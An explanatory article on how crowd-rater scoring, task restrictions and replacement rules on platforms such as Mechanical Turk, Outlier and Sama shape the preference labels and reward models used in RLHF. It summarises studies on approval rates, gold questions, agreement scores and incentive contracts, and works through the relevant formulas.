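# How Scoring, Task Restrictions and Replacement of Crowd Raters Affect the Preference Labels Behind Reward Models

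## Crowd raters, preference labels and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness, which people recognise more easily than they can define. The judgements come from paid raters, who usually work through an online platform or a contracting firm. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. The developer uses many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well.

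The company or researcher that orders the labels and sets the standard for them is the client. Clients may score each rater, limit what a rater can skip, and drop raters who fall short. They have good reason to do so, since some people click at random and collect the fee. But these rules may change what attentive raters choose, and changes in the labels can affect the chatbot.

### From the rater's screen to the chatbot

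*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how preference labels were collected in an early system at the AI company Anthropic. A rater typed a request for anything a text-based assistant might help with, saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from there, and each exchange brought a new pair, typically for a total of about four comparisons. In separate sessions, raters tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two.

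The screen also let raters show how strongly they preferred the chosen answer. The researchers dropped comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so most of that information never reached the reward model. Lambert reports in his online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that other projects also collect graded preferences and then reduce them to a two-way choice. The preferred answer may also be wrong, just less wrong than the other.

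To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = r(A) − r(B)

The difference g is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap affects the probability, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of −2 and −3. The gap can also be estimated from raters' choices, because g equals the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the estimated gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

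The reward model's scores are poor at first. For each label, the training procedure uses the formula to calculate the probability of the rater's choice, then adjusts the model to raise that probability. In Anthropic's system, only the person holding the conversation judged each pair, so the model had to estimate the 73% from other pairs with similar answers rather than from 100 votes on the same pair. In effect, it learns which features of an answer raters tend to reward, so a habit that many raters share affects it more than one person's mistake.

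Bai and colleagues checked the scores against comparisons they had held back and found that, for helpfulness, the predicted probabilities closely matched the raters' choices. They then used the score as the reward in training. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. They noted that a high score predicts what users will prefer only if the raters represent those users well.

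### Who the raters are

Much of the older research on raters comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an open crowd platform launched in 2005. Clients post small tasks, and registered workers choose which ones to do and earn a fee for each. Anthropic recruited raters there and hired others by the hour through Upwork, a freelancing site. Anthropic found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of its Mechanical Turk data.

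Mechanical Turk stopped taking new clients on 30 July 2026 and, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), closed permanently on 30 September. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer companies that recruit people to train AI models. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, AI developers now tend to rely on specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts.

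Expert marketplaces such as Mercor and Scale AI's Outlier belong to this newer trade. The word "expert" refers mainly to what the raters know, not to their terms of work. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) groups Outlier with crowdworking platforms because its workers are independent contractors paid per task.

A managed contractor employs its workers and puts them on a client's project in shifts. In Nairobi, Arends interviewed a former employee of one such firm, Sama, who worked from ten at night to six in the morning while software from the client, Meta, logged her productivity and bathroom breaks. Sama laid off more than 1,000 people in April 2026 after Meta gave notice that it was ending the engagement. Neither company answered Arends's request for comment. The workers handled data for Meta's AI systems, including its camera glasses, and Arends does not describe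 them as comparing chatbot answers. The account is therefore evidence of how such a workplace runs, but not of how it affects preference labels.

Lambert describes, from the buyer's side, a typical contract for preference labels, which might run for six weeks with labels arriving in weekly batches. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches, while both sides are still agreeing on what counts as good work.

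The older research is dated now that Mechanical Turk has closed, but it is not invalid. Workers in those studies could decline any task, clients could refuse to pay for finished work, and workers' records followed them from one client to the next. A finding that depends on one of these features applies to a contractor or an expert marketplace only if something similar exists there.

### Scoring, task restrictions and replacement rules

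Scoring means that a client or platform keeps a running measure of each rater's work and attaches consequences to it. The measure may be an approval rate (the share of submitted tasks that clients accepted), accuracy on gold questions (test tasks with an answer fixed in advance) or an agreement score (the share of labels that match those of other raters, a reviewer or the client). Kings Korodi, who co-founded an advocacy group for tech workers in Nairobi, told Arends that productivity and accuracy scores affect how fast workers work, how stable their income is and whether they keep the job.

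A task restriction limits which tasks a rater may decline, how long a task may take, or which answers the form accepts. For example, Lambert notes that a preference scale with an even number of steps has no midpoint, so a rater who sees no difference between two responses must still pick one as better.

A replacement rule removes a rater from a project and gives the work to someone else. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls mass rejections of finished work and account suspensions that she blames on faulty algorithms. She worked on the platform and organised for a workers' group there, so she writes as an advocate, and her account covers all kinds of task. Removal can change a dataset even if no rater's judgement changes, because it changes the rater pool, the set of people whose labels end up in the data. The threat of removal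 can also affect the raters who stay.

### Random error and systematic bias

The effect on the reward model depends on whether rater errors are random or favour a particular kind of answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) represents random errors in the Bradley-Terry formula with a commitment level between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward gap. If answer A's reward is 1 higher than answer B's, a fully committed rater prefers A with probability 0.73. The probability falls to 0.62 at a commitment level of one half and to 0.5 at zero. A remains the more likely choice at any level above zero, so with enough labels the order of the answers comes out right, but the estimated gap is too small. This result is theoretical, and it doesn't cover carelessness that favours long answers over short ones.

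Systematic bias shifts labels in one direction. Suppose that 73 of every 100 raters really prefer A, and another 10 prefer B but choose A because it is longer and they expect a reviewer to like length. The recorded share is then 83%. With 100 labels, that share varies by chance by about 4 percentage points; with 10,000 labels, by about 0.4. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the estimate of 83% more precise but does not bring it closer to 73%.

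Real preference labels contain errors like this. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful, yet the raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking. Presumably a link looks like evidence, and raters earn nothing extra for the time it takes to follow it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could cause a shared shift in raters' labels. If sustained stress changes what raters reward, and most raters on a project work under the same stress, their labels would lean the same way even though each person judges alone. Comparing raters would not remove the lean, since they would agree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and propose tests for it. Most public evidence of psychological strain among such workers comes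 from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is less for preference ranking.

### What a label can be biased against

A label is biased only relative to some standard, and people who write about RLHF do not all use the same one. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol to take. Answer A gives the dose in one line. Answer B adds a paragraph of warnings, which the client's guidelines require for medical questions. A rater prefers A, and would still prefer it after an hour's thought, but chooses B because of the guidelines. The label is correct by the client's written standard but wrong by the rater's own considered judgement. A third standard is the preferences of a population, such as everyone who will use the chatbot, but the rater and the client may not know what those people want.

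*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis, distinguishes three roles for raters. Raters may serve as an extension of the designers, answering as the designers would if they had the time. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or a representative group of raters may have some authority of its own to decide how the system should behave. OpenAI wanted raters to act as an extension of its designers when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In a passage that Coyne quotes, its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when they chose raters.

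Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose them for the quality of their writing. When the researchers later compared labels on about 320 pairs, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. That is a poor result if the raters are meant to apply the researchers' judgment, but it may not be a fault if they are meant to show what other people find helpful. On the same pairs, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Random error in the raters' labels could explain this, because a model trained on pooled labels averages out individual mistakes. However, the sample was small, and the researchers suspected it was a poor one.

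Whether replacing raters improves the data also depends on what the labels are meant to measure. Removing raters who depart from the client's answers helps a client that wants its own standard applied to thousands of new cases. It hurts a project meant to find out what a population prefers, because the raters removed may be the ones with a different view. Coyne advises such projects against using either gold questions or measures of agreement between raters. Many clients do not specify which kind of judgment they want. InstructGPT's instructions asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean company policy, community standards or the rater's own sense of the words.

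Raters may not have a considered judgement to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, but doubt that they do for contested or value-laden comparisons. A rater with no settled view in those cases seems to have little basis for resisting pressure from a score or a deadline.

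In two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The raters were judging harm rather than choosing between two answers, and the researchers filtered the data afterwards rather than studying actual dismissals. The changes are still large enough to make the composition of the rater pool a serious matter.

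### How much evidence concerns preference labels directly

Most experiments on scoring, task restrictions and replacement of crowd raters used labelling tasks other than preference labelling, and some of the arguments rest on theoretical models alone. The difference in tasks matters because many of the other tasks have a correct answer, such as whether a picture shows a cat, whereas two attentive raters can disagree about which answer is better. Liu and colleagues observe that this makes it hard to tell a careless rater from one with unusual taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) likewise finds that existing quality control methods are hard to apply to preference data.

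The most useful experiment would have comparable groups of raters judge the same pairs under different rules for scoring or removing raters, train a reward model on each group's labels, and compare the models' scores. Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 turn up no such experiment. Liu and colleagues ran something close to the rating part of it. They had 90 raters on Prolific judge pairs from a preference dataset, with a bonus that depended on check questions. They varied the kind of check question but did not train a reward model on the labels.

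*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on labels that the same raters had produced under different conditions, though only the raters' information and tools varied. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points. When the raters also had guidelines and notes on each task, the gain was 1.1 points. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation study, flipped up to 35% of labels at random before training and found that this noise accounted for most of overoptimisation, the point at which answers with higher scores stop being better. Random flips can simulate careless raters, but not raters who all lean towards what a reviewer wants.

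Published datasets do little to fill the gap. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that the available datasets usually don't record workload, breaks or time on task, and may not even include a rater identifier.

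## How platforms score raters

Platforms and contractors keep far more detailed records of raters' work than the published datasets contain. They turn some of these records into scores, and a rater with a low score can lose the fee for finished work, access to new tasks or a place on the project. Amazon published the rules for calculating Mechanical Turk scores. The best information on managed contractors comes from researchers who spent time in their offices.

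### Approval rate

Mechanical Turk calculated a worker's approval rate over every task they had submitted, according to Amazon's developer page *QualificationRequirement*. Amazon advised workers to return any task they couldn't complete correctly and assured them this would not affect their rating.

Workers could see their own rate, but clients could not look it up. A client could set a minimum rate, and the platform then either stopped workers below it from accepting the task or hid the task from them. Clients could also view a narrower figure, which Amazon's *Manage Workers* describes as the worker's approval rate on that client's own tasks. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* wrongly describes the minimum as covering only work done for the client who sets it. The formal definition counts all submissions, and researchers who used the minimum understood it that way.

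A rejected submission earned the worker nothing, although the client could keep the work. It also lowered the worker's approval rate, and the drop was larger for workers who had done fewer tasks. One rejection in 50 tasks gives a rate of 98%, a common cut-off, and a second rejection on the next task lowers it to 96%. Amazon considered swings of this size "statistically meaningless", so it held every worker's rate at 100% until they had submitted 100 tasks. At that point, a worker with three rejections dropped to 97% and needed 50 approvals in a row to reach 98%.

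Since new workers showed a perfect approval rate, clients could also require a minimum number of approved tasks. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found three recent computing papers that set the minimum at 1,000, while guides for other fields suggested 100, the number at which the approval rate starts to vary. To meet a minimum of 1,000, a worker first had to complete that many tasks for less selective clients.

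Some rejections had nothing to do with the quality of the work. CloudResearch's *New Safety Feature*, from a company that sells recruitment tools to researchers, describes clients who set up automatic approval incorrectly and rejected many submissions at once. If a worker with 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections has 30 tasks rejected this way, their approval rate falls to 97.1%, and they need 470 more approvals to get back to 98%. The client could reverse the rejections only within 30 days. In Turkopticon's petition *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, workers asked the platform to limit how many rejections counted when a client rejected everything, and suggested ten a day. Under that limit, the worker in the example would still have a 99% approval rate if all 30 rejections came on one day.

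### Why a high approval rate carries little information

Clients had good reasons to approve poor work. Amazon, in *Approving and rejecting work*, told them to reject a submission only when the worker had clearly made no effort, and not when the worker had misunderstood the task. If a client didn't review a submission in time, the platform approved it automatically. When a task costs a few cents, disputing a bad answer may not be worth the client's time. Rejecting work could also put off other workers. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015) reports an experiment on Mechanical Turk in which clients with good reputations attracted work at twice the rate of clients with bad ones, with no difference in quality.

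Most approval rates are close to 100%. If 30% of a worker's submissions are bad and clients reject only one bad submission in 20, the worker's approval rate is 98.5%, which passes a 98% filter.

Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Brexit Means Brexit*, when they hired Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. These labels record a writer's position, not a rater's preference. Eight workers labelled each post, and the researchers measured quality as agreement, the share of labels that matched the majority. In trial batches of 200 posts, requiring an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks raised agreement by 4.5%. The best combination of settings brought agreement to 0.798.

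When the full-scale work began, agreement fell to 0.746 in the first batch and 0.710 in the second. The researchers found that a few prolific workers were labelling without reading, either at random or in a fixed pattern that saved effort. All of them had passed the filter, which Rizoiu and colleagues blamed on clients' reluctance to reject work.

Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti (2014) had judged the approval rate much more favourably. They gave a personality survey to 458 Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates above 95% and 236 with lower rates. For most participants, the survey included attention checks, such as a question about whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. Among those who saw the checks, 2.6% of high-rated workers failed at least one, compared with 33.9% of low-rated workers. High-rated workers also gave more consistent answers to questions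 that measured the same trait, and adding attention checks did not improve their data.

The two studies do not contradict each other, because a filter can improve the average and still let some careless people through. The difference in tasks probably matters too. Each person filled in the survey once, so a careless worker could spoil only one response. In a labelling project, a few people may supply most of the data, as happened with Anthropic's Mechanical Turk labels. If one of them clicks at random, the share of bad labels will be much larger than the share of careless workers.

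Peer and colleagues also encountered this bunching of ratings when they tried to recruit workers with ratings below 90% for a second experiment. They got 30 responses in ten days, even after raising the fee from 70 cents to a dollar, while 537 high-rated workers responded in less than two days. The filter had few people left to exclude, possibly because low-rated workers had left the platform after so many tasks were closed to them.

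### Gold questions

Accuracy on gold questions measures work on the current project, so it doesn't depend on how willing other clients are to reject work. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, used gold questions for a task that resembles preference labelling. Workers read two human-written arguments on the same side of a debate and chose the one that most people would prefer. At least a fifth of each worker's judgements were on gold questions. The platform alerted workers when they failed one, which may have made them more careful. Workers who failed more than a set share, for example 20%, were removed from the task, and the researchers ignored all their judgements.

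With 20 gold questions, the 20% rule means that a worker needs at least 16 correct answers. Suppose a rater answers such questions correctly 85% of the time, comfortably above the required 80%, and that each answer is independent of the others. The probability of 15 or fewer correct answers comes from the binomial formula:

P(fail) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.85^k × 0.15^(20 − k), for k = 0 to 15, which is about 0.17

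So this rater fails about 17% of the time through bad luck. A worse rater, who is right 70% of the time, passes about 24% of the time. Longer tests separate the two better. With 100 gold questions and a passing score of 80, the better rater fails about 7% of the time and the worse one passes about 2% of the time. But the client has to pay for the extra answers and learns nothing new about the data from them.

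The more often good raters are tested, the more likely they are to fail a test. If the client sets a new 20-question test each week of a six-week contract, the rater who is right 85% of the time has a 67% chance of failing at least one.

The result also depends on how the client chose the right answers. Toledo and colleagues first built their gold pairs from arguments with very different quality ratings, and later from pairs on which at least 90% of workers had agreed. Workers could contest test questions they thought were wrong. A pair with 90% agreement is easy, so a rater who gets it right is probably paying attention but may still be poor at judging two answers of similar quality, which is where a client most needs careful raters. In their final cleaning of the pairs, Toledo and colleagues were more lenient and removed only workers who had failed at least 30% of the tests.

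### Agreement scores

After the filter failed, Rizoiu and colleagues scored each worker by Majority Agreement Proportion, the share of the worker's labels that match the majority label of the other people who judged the same posts. They flagged workers who scored below 0.25 and collected new labels for those workers' posts, which raised agreement in the two bad batches to 0.87 and 0.91. In later batches they accepted only workers who had scored at least 0.5 over 20 or more labels. Agreement across the whole project was 0.740, or 0.804 without the posts on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed.

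Part of the improvement is automatic, because removing people who disagree with the majority raises agreement with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Someone who chooses among three labels at random will match the majority about a third of the time, so the 0.25 cut-off would miss most random clickers who label many posts, although the later cut-off of 0.5 would catch them. Someone who always chose "neither" could pass both cut-offs, because 78% of the posts in the final dataset have that label.

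Cohen's kappa is an agreement score that adjusts for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their usual mix of answers but ignored the items. Suppose two raters comparing pairs of answers agree 80% of the time. If each picks the left-hand answer half the time, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. If each picks it 80% of the time, p_e is 0.68 and kappa is 0.38, because two raters who favour the left will often agree by chance.

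Toledo and colleagues calculated kappa for every two workers who had judged at least 50 of the same items, then averaged the values for each worker with at least five such partners. In the pair comparisons, the group averaged 0.42, and workers who averaged below 0.15 were discarded. When workers judged single arguments, average kappa was 0.69 on which side an argument supported, but only 0.1 on whether it was good enough to recommend to a friend for a speech. Workers evidently read the arguments with care but still disagreed about their quality.

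Agreement scores on preference labels depend on how difficult a rater's pairs are as well as how careful the rater is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an attentive rater agrees with the majority 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, but only 50% of the time when it is 0, the same rate as someone who clicks at random. A rater who happens to receive many close pairs will therefore score worse than an equally careful rater who receives easy ones. Agreement scores also require several people to judge the same pair, so a client that wants them has to pay for more than one label on some pairs.

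The company or researcher running the project usually calculates these scores after a batch comes in, so workers may not know how they are doing. Workers who know that agreement counts have a reason to guess what others will choose.

### Reviewer grades

Another person can check a rater's work directly. The crowd platform clickworker describes projects where the client spot-checks results, and longer or harder ones where the platform or the client checks every task before accepting it.

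*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how such checks become a score. One of the researchers spent 160 hours in 2022 at two offices of an Indian annotation company. The workers matched products for shopping sites, labelled maps and checked bills for shops without tills, so the study does not concern preference labels. Whenever a checker changed an answer, the company assumed the checker was right and recorded the original answer as the worker's error. It then used these errors to calculate each worker's accuracy rate.

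For preference labels, the rule would penalise a lot of honest disagreement. If 73% of attentive raters prefer answer A, two of them judging separately choose the same answer with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. A reviewer who judged the pair afresh would therefore mark a careful rater wrong about 39% of the time. A reviewer who can see the rater's choice may change only clear mistakes, which would lower the error rate. But the rate would then depend on how readily the reviewer overrules raters, and raters may try to learn what each reviewer likes.

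Accuracy rates also leave out the tasks that workers avoid, so skipping difficult items raises the rate without making workers more accurate. On the product-matching project, a worker could not tell whether an item was a film or a video game, and none of her colleagues was sure. One of them advised her to skip it because their managers would lecture them if accuracy dropped.

Companies can also use accuracy figures for commercial purposes. On the shop project, the company ran quality audits at its own expense, though the client had not asked for them. A manager reported 99.5% accuracy and used the audits to propose that the client pay for dedicated checkers.

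### Speed and activity measures

The simplest measure of speed is the number of tasks finished in an hour. At the Indian company, workers entered their hourly counts in a shared spreadsheet, and one team leader told them they could leave for lunch only if they had done 25 tasks an hour. Team leaders also used the counts to spot technical faults and workers who had questions. One team leader worried about low morning counts because people might then rush in the afternoon and make more errors.

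Work on the shop project arrived unpredictably, so an hourly target made little sense there. The company instead used average handling time, the total time spent on tasks divided by their number. Each day an internal team calculated it for every worker and type of task, then coloured the result green if it met a baseline agreed with the client and red if it didn't. A single task can shift this average, just as a single rejection can shift an approval rate. Someone who does 49 tasks in 0.9 minutes each and one difficult task in 7 minutes averages 1.02 minutes, and would be marked red if the baseline were one minute.

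The client strongly influenced the baseline. Before a project started, workers tried out the tasks for about an hour and proposed a target. On a mapping project, their trial suggested 50 tasks an hour, but the client pressed for 60 or 70. Managers at the company complained that a short trial is a poor guide to how fast someone can work after weeks of doing the same thing all day.

In October 2026, the newspaper La Nación reported on a study of Outlier, a platform where people compare chatbot answers. For the study, by the research group DiPLab and the technical group Reversing.Works, 35 European contributors shared their computers' network traffic. Outlier's software recorded keystrokes and mouse movements and took screenshots. One contributor described judging two answers against the project's criteria and then choosing a winner. La Nación does not report whether Outlier uses the recordings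 to score anyone, and Scale AI did not answer the newspaper's questions.

Time can affect pay even if it is not part of a score. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that platforms reduced contractors' pay for overtime. It draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of whom worked on training language models.

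Any of these records may also describe the wrong person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports a black market in European accounts for AI training, including Outlier accounts. A buyer would presumably take over the account's history. One contributor told the DiPLab researchers that Outlier had asked her to verify her identity seven or eight times in two years, possibly because accounts are sold.

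### Composite scores

The Indian company combined productivity, accuracy and "goodwill" into a single performance score from 1 to 4. Productivity and accuracy came from the hourly counts, handling times and error records. For goodwill, managers considered whether a worker complied with requests, volunteered for tasks, supported colleagues, often asked for time off and adapted to changes in the work. They turned these judgments into a number and added it to the rest of the score.

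The goodwill part of the score makes some sense for the company, because workers often turned their screens towards a neighbour to ask for a second opinion, and this help didn't count towards the neighbour's accuracy rate. But the combined score is hard to interpret as a measure of label quality, because a worker who makes more mistakes can receive the same score as one who takes more days off. A manager who keeps the highest scorers is therefore selecting partly for availability and obedience.

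Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied only two offices of one company, and other contractors may use different formulas. But their account shows how a score that appears to measure skill can depend on a client's deadlines and targets.

### How common scoring is, and how workers see it

Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) draws on a survey of almost 4,000 online platform workers in 15 countries, which the European Union agency ran with the European Labour Authority. The workers included software developers and teachers as well as people who do small online tasks. About 78% said that a platform tracked their time, 67% that it monitored their communications and 53% that it monitored their screens. Points or rating systems affected 71% to 76% of workers, depending on the group, and leaderboards affected 64% to 70%.

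Penalties were less common, and about a third of the workers faced no sanctions for poor performance. More than 40% worked under a system of warnings, and between 20% and 27% used platforms that could suspend or dismiss them immediately if their work fell below a threshold. More than half of those who provided AI services were under what Eurofound calls comprehensive control, which combines heavy monitoring, rankings, limited choice of tasks and sanctions. "AI services" may cover much more than labelling, and Eurofound does not give separate figures for people who compare chatbot answers.

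Many workers seem content with these arrangements. A CloudResearch survey of Mechanical Turk workers found no widespread complaints of mistreatment by clients, and the workers reported more trust in clients on the platform than in employers elsewhere. *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (Combs, 2025) describes a report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, which found that many annotators regarded the job as a step towards a better career. Scale AI commissioned that report, and CloudResearch's business depends on online workers. Surveys of current workers also tend to miss people who have lost their accounts. Still, these findings are a useful check on what campaigners report, since campaigners are more likely to hear from people with a grievance.

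A score also matters more to workers who depend more on the income. Only about 7% of the Mechanical Turk workers CloudResearch studied treated the platform as something like a full-time job. Many of the European contributors in the DiPLab study earned between 70% and 100% of their income from Outlier, and would lose that income if they lost access.

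## How monitoring and pay change effort

Clients tie pay and future work to scores because, if nobody checks, a rater earns more by being careless. If a comparison pays 50 cents, a rater who takes three minutes to read both answers properly earns $10 an hour, while one who clicks after ten seconds earns $180. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and complained that people cheat the system and then object when they lose the work. Most careless labels probably have more ordinary causes than cheating. *How Humans Help LLMs* names exhaustion and lack of expertise, and assumes that ordinary people will start giving random answers to save effort if no one assesses them.

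### The careful-or-coin-flip model

*How Humans Help LLMs* turns this assumption into a theoretical model of preference labelling. For each pair of answers, a rater judges carefully with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise flips a coin. If p is the probability that a careful rater would choose answer A, then

P(label is A) = η × p + (1 − η) × 1/2

If a careful rater chooses A with probability p = 0.73, a rater who is careful 80% of the time chooses it with probability 0.684, and one who never reads the answers chooses it with probability 0.5. Carelessness therefore moves choices towards an even split, which makes reward gaps look smaller than they are.

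The rater chooses η. Care takes effort, and in the model each further increase in η takes at least as much effort as the one before. If the pay is the same whatever the rater does, extra care only adds effort, so the rater does best by setting η to zero. The client would gain from a higher η but cannot observe it. Economists call this moral hazard, because the rater decides how careful to be while the client bears most of the harm from carelessness.

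What the client can see is the result of checks. An expert might judge some of the pairs again, and the client then counts how often the two labels match. If the expert chooses A with probability q, then

P(match) = 1/2 + 2η × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

When p and q are both 0.73, a fully careful rater matches the expert 61% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin matches 50% of the time. Telling them apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 240 checks. Telling a fully careful rater from one who is careful 80% of the time takes nearly 6,000 checks, but only about 190 if the pairs are clearer and p and q are both 0.95.

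The paper makes a more optimistic calculation with four real preference datasets, assuming that the checker knows the exact value of p for every pair. In three of the datasets, where many pairs are close, a client would still need 100 to 500 checks per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. A rater might produce 1,000 labels a week, so if these checks were weekly, experts would redo a large part of the work. The client could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to assess them. The paper proposes having raters judge some pairs twice and counting how often they agree with themselves.

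### Threshold bonuses and proportional pay

The client then bases pay on the number of checks a rater passes. Under a threshold contract, the rater receives a fixed bonus for passing enough checks. Under a proportional contract, pay rises with the share of checks passed. For example, a client that makes 100 checks could pay $20 for 80 or more passes, or 25 cents for every pass. A rater with 80 passes earns $20 either way. A rater on course for 90 gains nothing from another pass under the threshold contract, but gains 25 cents under the proportional one.

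*How Humans Help LLMs* compares both contracts with an ideal in which the client can see η and pay for it directly. Real contracts fall short because the results of checks depend partly on luck, and a rater who might miss the bonus by bad luck will want higher average pay in return for the risk. If raters cared only about their average pay, a proportional contract could reach the ideal with a single check.

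With n checks, the client's shortfall from the ideal shrinks at these rates:

Threshold contract: 1 / √(n log n)

Proportional contract: 1 / n

Increasing the number of checks, n, from 100 to 1,000 would therefore reduce the shortfall to about a quarter of its size with a threshold bonus, and to a tenth with proportional pay. The formulas give only the rate at which the shortfall shrinks when n is large, not its initial size. In this model, no contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n.

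The threshold contract improves slowly as the number of checks grows because raters adjust to it. With more checks, luck matters less, and a rater who is comfortably above the pass mark becomes almost certain of the bonus. Extra care then earns almost nothing, so the rater eases off until failing becomes a real risk again. *How Humans Help LLMs* contrasts this with an earlier result by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, who assumed that people choose from a limited set of effort levels. In their model, the shortfall from a threshold bonus disappears exponentially fast, because someone who can only be careful or careless, for example, cannot ease off slightly.

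Liu and colleagues point out that a client using a threshold contract can set the pass mark to keep a rater's effort close to a chosen level, while a proportional contract gives no such guarantee. A client that needs a minimum standard may therefore prefer a threshold contract, even if it costs more.

These results are theoretical, backed by simulations with assumed values for effort and pay. The model fixes the number of labels in advance, so raters cannot earn more by rushing through extra tasks. It also treats every careless label as a coin flip, but a rater who saves effort by always choosing the longer answer could pass many checks if the experts also tend to prefer longer answers.

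### A bonus for correct gold questions

Liu and colleagues' experiment with 90 raters on Prolific comes closest to testing these ideas on preference labels. Each rater saw nine requests, most of them for help with something harmful or illegal, and chose the safer of two answers to each. Two of the nine were gold questions. Raters read in the task description that they would receive a bonus, worth half the base payment, only if they answered the gold questions correctly.

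For 45 of the raters, the two gold questions were ordinary pairs where a reward model gave one answer a probability above 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer. The remaining seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers picked pairs where a reward model gave a probability above 90% to the answer preferred in the original dataset. They counted that answer as correct.

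Among raters who saw ordinary-looking gold questions, those who got both right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the added instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. So the ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless raters better, with a gap of 11 percentage points rather than 7. But with 45 raters in each group and seven pairs per rater, this difference could easily be chance.

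One of the instructed questions required raters to select an answer that explained how to humiliate an ex-partner on social media. A rater who missed the instruction but correctly saw that the other answer was safer would have failed the check, so failing it was not always a sign of poor judgement.

The results concern which questions identify careful raters. They do not show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone in the experiment could earn it. Testing that would have required a group with no bonus.

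### Higher fees and accuracy bonuses in other tasks

Experiments outside preference labelling have compared levels and kinds of pay. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) paid Mechanical Turk workers various rates to put images in order and solve word puzzles. Workers on higher rates completed more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they may not have seen the higher rate as a reason to take extra care. Raising the rate for every task also increases pay equally for careless and careful answers.

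Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tied extra pay to the quality of work. Bonuses improved proofreading, where people find more mistakes if they look for longer, but they didn't improve every task. Ho and colleagues concluded that for bonuses to help, a task has to be "effort-responsive", meaning that more effort produces better work. The bonus also had to be large enough for workers to notice, while the exact quality needed to earn it mattered less. Workers seemed to believe that clients might reject very poor work, so even a fixed fee gave them some reason to be careful. This suggests that assuming workers make no effort under fixed pay is too pessimistic for platforms where clients can refuse to pay.

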